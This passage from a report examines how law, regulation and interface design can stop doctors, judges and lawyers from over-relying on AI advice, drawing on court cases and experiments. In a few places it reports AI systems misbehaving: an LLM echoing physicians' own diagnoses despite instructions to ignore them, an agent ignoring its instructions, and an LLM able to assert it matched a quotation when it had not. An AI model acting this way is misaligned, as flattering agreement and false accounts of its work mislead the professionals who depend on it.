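Justice Abrahamson, also concurring, would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. This would at least show whether a judge understood the score. The Supreme Court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, then repeatedly asked at the hearing how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

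The ruling required little of Northpointe, which didn't have to reveal its tool's weights. The company had a mild incentive to test the tool on people in Wisconsin, because the court said such a study could allow the state to remove one of the warnings. Judges have a stronger incentive to write down their reasons than to check the score, although Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers about his history that he could verify. The rule therefore requires more than a judge's presence, but a judge can satisfy it with a well-written explanation and without much review.

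### Warnings and explanations for doctors

In US product liability law, the learned-intermediary doctrine similarly depends on a professional between the company and the person at risk. The manufacturer of a prescription drug or medical device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor can weigh the risks for each patient. The doctrine doesn't excuse an inadequate warning or protect a manufacturer from claims that it designed or made the product badly.

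Courts developed this doctrine for drugs, and it fits AI advice less well. A doctor who reads on a label that a drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease can check whether her patient has it. A notice that software sometimes makes mistakes doesn't help her work out which recommendation is wrong. If courts accepted such a notice as adequate, developers would have little reason to do more. Doctors would benefit much more from a warning that a sepsis alert misses two-thirds of episodes, or that a model wrongly treats asthma as a sign of low risk.

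The doctrine also applies whether or not the doctor uses the warning. A patient's claim often fails if a better warning wouldn't have changed what the doctor did, so a manufacturer can avoid liability because the doctor never reads warnings. The California Supreme Court narrowed this protection in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024). It held that a patient can also link an inadequate warning to the injury by showing that the doctor would have passed on a stronger one and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment. The doctor's incentive to be careful comes mainly from malpractice law, where the test is whether she acted reasonably.

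The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts more emphasis on whether a doctor can check the advice. Under a law passed in 2016, software that advises health professionals isn't a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
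- It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The FDA's non-binding guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued earlier that month. For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested it and what data they used. It also recommends that the software point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data.

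Software that analyses medical images, such as a program that looks for tumours on a scan, remains a device however carefully a radiologist reviews its findings. Human review also doesn't exempt software meant for urgent decisions, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA cites automation bias as part of its reasoning about urgent decisions. For example, it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it does regulate a version that predicts problems in the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington notes in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't explained exactly which decisions are "time critical".

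The test gives developers a strong incentive to explain their software, since this can spare them device regulation, but it gives doctors no direct incentive to read the explanation. Software can pass if it makes an independent review possible, even if hardly anyone carries one out. Similarly, few people in Ding's experiment checked the citations. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing, which could show whether doctors understand an explanation, but probably not how often they will open it during a busy shift.

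Software that passes the test isn't a device, so the FDA doesn't review its accuracy before doctors start using it. That makes doctors' own checking more important.

### Adding a human doesn't make a tool low-risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Article 6(3) exempts some otherwise high-risk systems if they don't materially influence decisions. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a human has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepare for an assessment.

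According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a vendor can't exempt a system from the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement. The Commission says that a system which recommends an outcome in a specific case plays a decisive role, even if a human can reject the recommendation. Systems that profile people, for instance by predicting their behaviour from personal data, can never be exempt, so a tool that scores a person's risk of reoffending would not qualify.

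The Commission's examples show where it draws the line for legal tools:

| What the tool does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the facts of the case | High-risk |
| Picks precedents by analysing the facts, and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by type of case | Exempt |
| Checks a judge's finished draft for factual questions it missed | Exempt, if it doesn't suggest the answers |
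| Searches case law by keyword for a judge | Not covered |
| Helps a party's lawyer prepare a court filing | Not covered |

An LLM could write the same mistaken analysis for a judge and for a party's lawyer, but only the judge's use would count as high-risk under the Act, because the lawyer doesn't act on behalf of the court. The Act's high-risk rules therefore won't do much about invented citations in lawyers' filings.

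The exemption gives developers an incentive to build tools that help before or after the judge's assessment but don't affect the assessment itself. Because developers classify their own systems, they also have an incentive to understate a tool's influence, although regulators can challenge the classification. The Commission tries to prevent this by assessing connected components as one system. It also says that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service doesn't help a company whose marketing promotes those uses. The draft guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

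Medical AI usually counts as high-risk by another route, because it is a product or safety component that needs an outside assessment under EU product law. The Article 6(3) exemption doesn't apply to those systems.

Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

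None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for tools such as those used by judges, but an amendment postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for those tools as 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, the European Commission gives 2 August 2028.

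Article 14 comes closer than the FDA's test to requiring effective review, because it covers the reviewers as well as the information they receive. But knowing about automation bias protects people only weakly against it, as Skitka found after teaching students about it. The Act also sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors a reviewer must catch. A court that gave an official one minute per file would struggle to argue that it had supported her properly, but a court that gave her five minutes might be able to.

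The EU AI Act's duties on human oversight fall mainly on developers and on the organisations that use the systems. A doctor or judge can cite these duties when demanding training and time, but Article 14 doesn't make either personally liable for approving a bad recommendation.

### When a score is itself a decision

A German woman, identified in court papers as OQ, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked what data it held on her, SCHUFA disclosed her credit score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

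EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores that the German agency SCHUFA supplies to banks, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when someone else "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's choice counted as a decision, the right wouldn't apply to SCHUFA's score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

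The Court also reasoned that if it accepted SCHUFA's argument, nobody would owe OQ the explanation that the law was meant to guarantee. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Northpointe had also relied on trade secrecy, but the Wisconsin court responded by warning the judge about it, while the EU Court treated SCHUFA as a decision-maker with duties of its own.

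This is the clearest legal rejection of the claim that an adviser isn't responsible because someone else decides. A bank employee's formal approval doesn't necessarily protect the company that produced the score. Such scoring is unlawful unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The company must also provide safeguards. At least when it relies on a contract or consent, these include the person's right to have a human intervene.

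The Court didn't say how strongly someone must draw on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff examine each applicant's income and debts and would have refused 95 of them without the score, the score accounts for only three refusals. If they look only at the score, it determines almost every outcome. The refusal rate is 98% in both cases, so a court needs evidence about how the bank reaches its decisions. The ruling also gives the scoring company a reason to want real review by its clients, since that could take the score outside the rule. The bank's staff have less reason to change how they decide, unless the scoring company or a regulator presses the bank.

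The same reasoning could apply to a hospital that nearly always follows a score when deciding whom to treat, and the law restricts automated decisions based on health data even further. The reasoning wouldn't directly apply to a bail score, because a separate EU directive governs criminal justice data, although that directive has a similar rule. A judge who overrode a score as often as the one in Dane County would also be hard to compare with SCHUFA's clients.

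### Liability for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturers weren't negligent. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. The 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software counted as a product, continues to cover products put on the market earlier.

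The new directive gives little weight to who made the final decision. If a defect and another person's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced. Suppose a defective diagnostic tool wrongly labels a scan clear, a doctor carelessly accepts the result, and the patient suffers €100,000 of harm. The patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer. The manufacturer may then try to recover part of it from the doctor or hospital under national law, but it can't use its contract with the hospital to limit what it owes the patient.

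The patient still has to show that the tool was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. One wrong answer isn't enough, because a tool that misses one tumour in 20 might still be safer than the alternatives. But courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the patient has shown that one is likely but the product's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

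Courts judging a product's safety must consider how people will foreseeably use it. Under the directive's recitals, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration by someone operating machinery. A patient could similarly argue that the manufacturer should have expected radiologists to pay less attention after an AI tool had given hundreds of correct results. Courts haven't yet decided whether that argument is valid, but it gives developers a reason to study how people use their tools in practice.

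The directive has large gaps. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. A client who loses a lawsuit because an LLM misstated the time limit can't claim under it, and neither can a defendant whom a judge jails because of a faulty score.

How courts will treat written advice is also unclear. In *Krone*, a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper, a column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured. The EU Court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was a service separate from the printed paper. The revised directive still excludes information as such. Software that misreads a scan looks much more like a faulty product than a newspaper does, but a chatbot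 that gives the wrong dose is harder to classify.

The directive gives developers an incentive to prevent errors, including those a professional should have caught. It does not require a professional to review the output, and it does not reward a company for adding a reviewer who does not actually check it. Doctors remain subject to national malpractice law, so their incentive to check depends on how much of the compensation they or their hospitals eventually pay. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI.

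### Why lawyers and judges answer for what they sign

Lawyers can't pass responsibility for a filing to the company that supplied their software, because they themselves owe the duty to the court. The court relies on them to present real law and can discipline them directly. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who submits a signed filing certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis.

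In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one lawyer researched and wrote the filing with ChatGPT's help, and a colleague signed it because only the colleague was admitted to practise in that court. The colleague hadn't read any of the cited cases. The judge held that both had violated Rule 11 and ordered them and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must still make sure their filings are accurate.

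Carelessness alone would also not have been enough for a sanction, because the judge was acting on the court's own initiative and the standard that applied required bad faith. The judge found bad faith partly because the lawyers kept standing by the cases after the other side and the court had questioned those cases. The judge wrote that the matter would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem earlier. Lawyers therefore have a strong incentive to correct an invented citation once someone notices it. Their incentive to look for one beforehand depends on the chance of being caught and on what clients and professional regulators might do.

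Rule 11 requires a real inquiry, and just being present and signing doesn't satisfy it. But courts usually investigate only after someone can't find a cited case. They are less likely to notice when a lawyer cites a real case for a point it doesn't support. Sanctions also put no direct pressure on the AI company, which isn't a party to the lawsuit, although law firms may stop buying a product that embarrasses them.

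Under the October 2025 guidance on AI for judges in England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name. The guidance advises them against using AI for research that they can't verify independently. It also notes that judges generally don't have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. The parties may therefore never learn that an AI system wrote part of a draft or how carefully the judge checked it.

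Judges are generally immune from claims for damages over their decisions, so a judge who adopts a bad draft is unlikely to owe the losing party anything. That party's main remedy is an appeal. An appeal court can correct a mistake of law or send the case back if the reasons are inadequate, which gives judges an incentive to issue judgments that survive scrutiny. An LLM can help a judge produce such a judgment even when the judge has barely read the file. If the draft contains plausible reasons and real citations, the appeal court may be unable to tell whether the judge made the decision or only approved the draft.

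## How tools and workflows can keep professional judgement independent

Software could ask judges for their view of a case and save it before showing them an AI's draft. This would show whether they had formed a view before reading the draft, but it may or may not improve their decisions.

### Judging before seeing the advice

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had 150 lay people in Spain judge three criminal defendants. For each defendant, participants read seven witness statements, all pointing the same way, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw a supposed AI's assessment, which they could confirm or modify. The AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third.

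One group gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other group gave it afterwards. These are the results for the third defendant:

| Accurate answers | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Response to the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People's own judgements were much worse when they had already seen the AI's wrong assessment. However, many of those who judged first gave up a correct answer once they saw it. Their responses to the AI were not significantly more accurate than those of people who had seen the assessment first.

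Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI. Another 32 agreed with the witnesses, so the remaining 32 must have settled on "medium". Some of these may have chosen "medium" from the start, but others had apparently compromised between the witnesses and the AI. A court that counted only agreement with the AI would miss this harm, because these people had formally overruled the AI.

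A second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, gave much the same result. Wrong advice again distorted people's own judgements if they saw it first. But once everyone had seen the advice, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases where it was wrong, compared with 29.5% of those who had seen it first.

Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human should judge first, the AI should give a second opinion, and another person or a committee should resolve disagreements. They didn't test this arrangement, but it fits their results better than letting people revise their first answer after seeing the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, people's first answers were more accurate than their revised ones, so it is worth showing the first answer to someone else before it is changed.

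### Why order had a different effect on doctors

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested both orders with 70 US physicians. Each had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI analysed each case first, while in the other, the physicians wrote down their own answers before consulting it. The software could then produce a table comparing the two analyses, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

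Physicians scored 85% when the AI's analysis came first and 82% when it came second. The difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. Order did seem to matter for the final diagnosis and next steps, where physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

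This doesn't contradict the experiments with defendants. The researchers planted no errors in the advice physicians received, and the AI alone averaged 87%, compared with 75% for physicians before they consulted it, so moving towards its answer usually helped. The trial gives a hospital some reason to let a good AI answer first, but it doesn't show what happens when the AI is badly wrong. Even this AI's second opinions lowered physicians' scores for diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases, while raising them in 52.

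The trial also showed that a physician's answers can influence an LLM's second opinion. Physicians in that group pasted their own answers into the software along with the case, and the LLM had instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis still included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it hadn't.

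An AI that echoes its user's judgement is dangerous because people welcome agreement. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted AI triage recommendations more, and were more likely to accept them, when they matched their own judgement. If the AI repeats a doctor's own diagnosis, the doctor may mistake it for an independent second opinion. A fairly simple remedy is for the software to analyse the case and save the result before it receives the doctor's answer.

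Judging first also takes time. In an analysis the researchers added after the trial, it added 92 seconds per case among physicians who followed the instructions, or about half an hour a day for a doctor with 20 patients. Among all physicians, the difference was 57 seconds and not statistically significant.

### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance of advice, for instance by hiding the advice until the user has made a choice. The best-known early test with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave them advice, which was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

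Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or choose an ingredient themselves. The results for these three forcing methods are combined here because they didn't differ significantly.

| Chose the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals with wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

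Forcing reduced the share of people who followed the wrong advice from 64% to 48%. But people still did much worse on those meals than they would have without AI, and forcing barely changed overall accuracy.

If forcing helped when the AI was wrong and made no difference overall, it probably did some harm when the AI was right. The averages imply that when the advice was right, people chose correctly on about 72% of meals if they saw it immediately and 67% with forcing. The gap is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, forcing would lower people's overall accuracy from 69% to 65%.

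Participants also found the forcing methods more complex. A hospital that chose the design its staff found simplest might therefore get the one that did worst when the AI was wrong.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

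In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried prompts closer to what a lawyer reviewing a draft might see. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted errors in three of them. Before giving feedback on the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

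The assumptions prompt led to significantly less over-reliance than the what-if prompt, but neither differed significantly from having no prompt. The abstract nevertheless reports that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance". One of the paper's adjusted analyses links the assumptions prompt to less accurate feedback than no prompt. Participants thought the what-if prompt was more helpful, although the group that used it over-relied the most.

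### Reflection machines and defeaters

A more ambitious proposal is a "reflection machine", software that questions a professional's conclusion without recommending one of its own. Suppose a lawyer accepts a legal research tool's answer that her client has six years to sue. The machine might ask whether she has checked when the client first learned of the damage. She would look into it and then keep or change her answer.

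A defeater is a specific reason for the lawyer to doubt the tool. Jovchevski and colleagues describe two kinds, taken from a framework by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the basis of the advice, such as the lack of any cases from the past two years in the tool's database. A rebutting defeater is evidence for a different answer, such as a recent appeal decision that applied a three-year limit.

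Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias. This is plausible, since a rebutting defeater shows people evidence against the advice that they might not have looked for. But the tool has to find that evidence first, and if it had known about the appeal decision, it should have changed its advice. Rebutting defeaters therefore make most sense when a separate system checks the tool, or when the evidence points both ways.

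Jovchevski and colleagues argue for building such tools but don't test whether the tools improve decisions. In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) adapt the Socratic method to produce questions about matters such as assumptions, reasons and alternatives. They discussed the questions with five medical and educational researchers, but they also left measuring the effect to future work.

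Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection machines don't suit decisions people must make in seconds, that answering the questions may become routine, and that too many defeaters could overwhelm people or lead them to ignore every one. A defeater that often challenges sound advice would also make professionals reject more of that advice, as misplaced hedges did in the puzzle experiment.

They are less worried that people will defer to the reflection machine itself, because it asks questions rather than asserting facts. But it could still cause a new kind of omission error. If it usually asks about kidney disease when a drug is dangerous for the kidneys, a doctor may take the absence of a question as a sign that the drug is safe.

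An LLM may also fail to ask the questions its designers intended. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined a trial in which people reflected either with an AI agent or by writing in a journal. The agent was instructed to ask gently challenging questions but almost never did. It did follow an instruction to get a decision at each step, and the participants it pressed more often for decisions had more doubts afterwards. People who answered the same decision questions in a journal did not show this harm. A hospital might therefore do better to start with a short written form than with a chatbot.

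### What a sign-off should record

The simplest form of sign-off is an approval button. In Catalonia, officials confirm or modify ratings of prisoners' risk of reoffending from a system called RisCanvi. According to figures cited by Agudo and colleagues, they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend.

These figures don't prove that officials approve ratings without thinking, because most of the agreement could concern low-risk prisoners, whom the system may usually rate correctly. But the procedure favours agreement, because an official who changes a rating needs another person to validate the change. The buttons themselves may matter less, since participants in the experiments with defendants had the same two options, and only 25 of the 150 in the first experiment accepted the wrong assessment.

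Professionals could instead record their own reasons. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that a nominal human check can satisfy a procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged. It recommends that hospitals specify who reviews AI-assisted decisions, when, with what information and authority, and how they document the review. These recommendations are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them. The closest evidence comes from the accountability experiments, which had mixed results.

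The timing of a professional's written reasons probably matters a lot. A judge who explains her decision after reading an AI's draft can paraphrase the draft, or have an LLM do it for her. If she writes two sentences of reasons before seeing the draft, she can't have taken them from it. Comparing them with her final decision also shows when the draft may have changed her mind, which a log of approvals can't show. Where the right answer later becomes known, the court could check whether those changes were improvements.

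The form should ask the professional for reasons whether she accepts or rejects the advice, so that agreeing isn't the easier choice. But at two minutes each, writing reasons for 40 decisions a day would take 80 minutes, and people under that pressure will soon be pasting in the same sentence. The record could also protect the professional more than the patient, just as reading a scan twice may protect radiologists more than their patients.

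### Does "the decision is yours" tell the user anything?

A general warning that AI makes mistakes isn't enough to protect people from wrong advice, as the experiments by Vicente and Matute showed. An assistant's message is more useful if it describes what the software did and didn't do in this case.

| Subject | Vague wording | Wording the user can act on |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | "AI can make mistakes." | "The answer depends on when your client discovered the damage, which the file doesn't show." |
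| Sources | "Based on leading authorities." | "This quotation matches paragraph 14 of the judgment. No later appeals checked." |
| Role | "The decision is yours." | "This analysis used the referral letter but not the patient's test results." |

The specific messages have to be true. An LLM can produce the sentence about paragraph 14 without having matched anything, so the software should generate that sentence from a record of the search, not from the LLM's own account. The software should also hedge only where its hedges have proved better than chance at picking out errors.

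Telling users "the decision is yours" does inform some people. Someone representing himself in court may believe a legal chatbot's confident answer settles the matter, and he needs to know that no lawyer has reviewed it. But telling him where he can get the answer checked would help him more.

A judge or doctor already knows that the decision is hers, so a sentence reminding her of this gives her no new information. It looks the same beside a right answer and a wrong one, so it doesn't help her tell them apart. In the personnel selection experiment, a reminder of responsibility did not clearly make people check more. Such a sentence may therefore be useful mainly to the vendor, who can point to it after something has gone wrong.

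A vendor's statement that doctors must verify every answer describes a real division of work if the software also gives them the evidence, the time and an easy way to disagree. If the vendor also advertises that its tool saves doctors from reading the chart, the statement mostly shifts blame to the doctors.

### A design for a legal research tool

Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether a client's claim comes too late. She types the question and the facts, then writes her provisional answer in a sentence or two. The software prepares its own answer without access to hers and shows the two side by side.

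The tool also sets out its argument step by step, with each step linked to the passage it depends on. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) give some reason to think this would help in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They had 80 people answer logic questions from the US law school admission test with advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw an LLM's explanation got 72.5%. The explanations helped people accept more of the right advice and correct more of the wrong advice, but people still left over half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

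The benefit of explanations may depend on the kind of problem. On visual puzzles, explanations didn't improve accuracy any more than the AI's answer alone did, and in one experiment they only made people more confident. A legal argument is more like the logic questions, because a reader can follow it and notice where it fails. But she can't tell from the argument alone whether a cited case supports it, so she also needs the links.

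If a lawyer's answer conflicts with the AI tool's, a colleague reads both, without knowing which came from the AI, before the lawyer revises hers. Before she exports the memo, the tool removes any citation whose linked passage she hasn't opened and prompts her to explain in one sentence why she accepts or rejects the AI's conclusion.

| Feature | Finding behind it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
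| Provisional answer first | Wrong advice distorted later judgements, as Agudo and colleagues found | Moderate for the first answer, but no clear benefit for the final one |
| AI answers without seeing the lawyer's view | The AI often repeated physicians' diagnoses in the trial by Everett and colleagues | Limited, from a small sample of cases |
| Step-by-step argument | Explanations improved answers to logic questions, as Cohen and colleagues found | Limited, from one small experiment with lay people |
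| Links to exact passages | People skip checks that take too long | Indirect, since PaperTrail's links to evidence lowered trust without changing how much people edited |
| Colleague resolves disagreements | Suggested by Agudo and colleagues | No evidence |
| Source of each answer hidden from the colleague | An AI label made teachers correct harsh marks less fully | Indirect, with no effect on lenient marks |
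| Unopened citations removed | Few people open citations voluntarily | No evidence |
| Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting | Asking only for reasons to reject makes agreement easier | No evidence |

The tool doesn't show a confidence percentage, because the lawyer couldn't tell from a single figure for a whole memo which citation to open. It also doesn't let her adjust how it ranks cases. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on reducing bias from clinical AI, describes an experiment in which people who thought they had customised a recommendation system followed it more, whether it was right or wrong.

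The most useful feature may be the removal of citations the lawyer hasn't opened, though nobody has shown that it works. It would stop her from filing a case she has never looked at, but it can't make her read the passage properly. Each extra citation also adds to her reading time. If the tool saves three hours, each case takes ten minutes to read, and the provisional answer and final reasons take another ten minutes together, she still saves time with up to 16 cases and breaks even at 17. Beyond that, she has a good reason to delete the ones the argument doesn't need.
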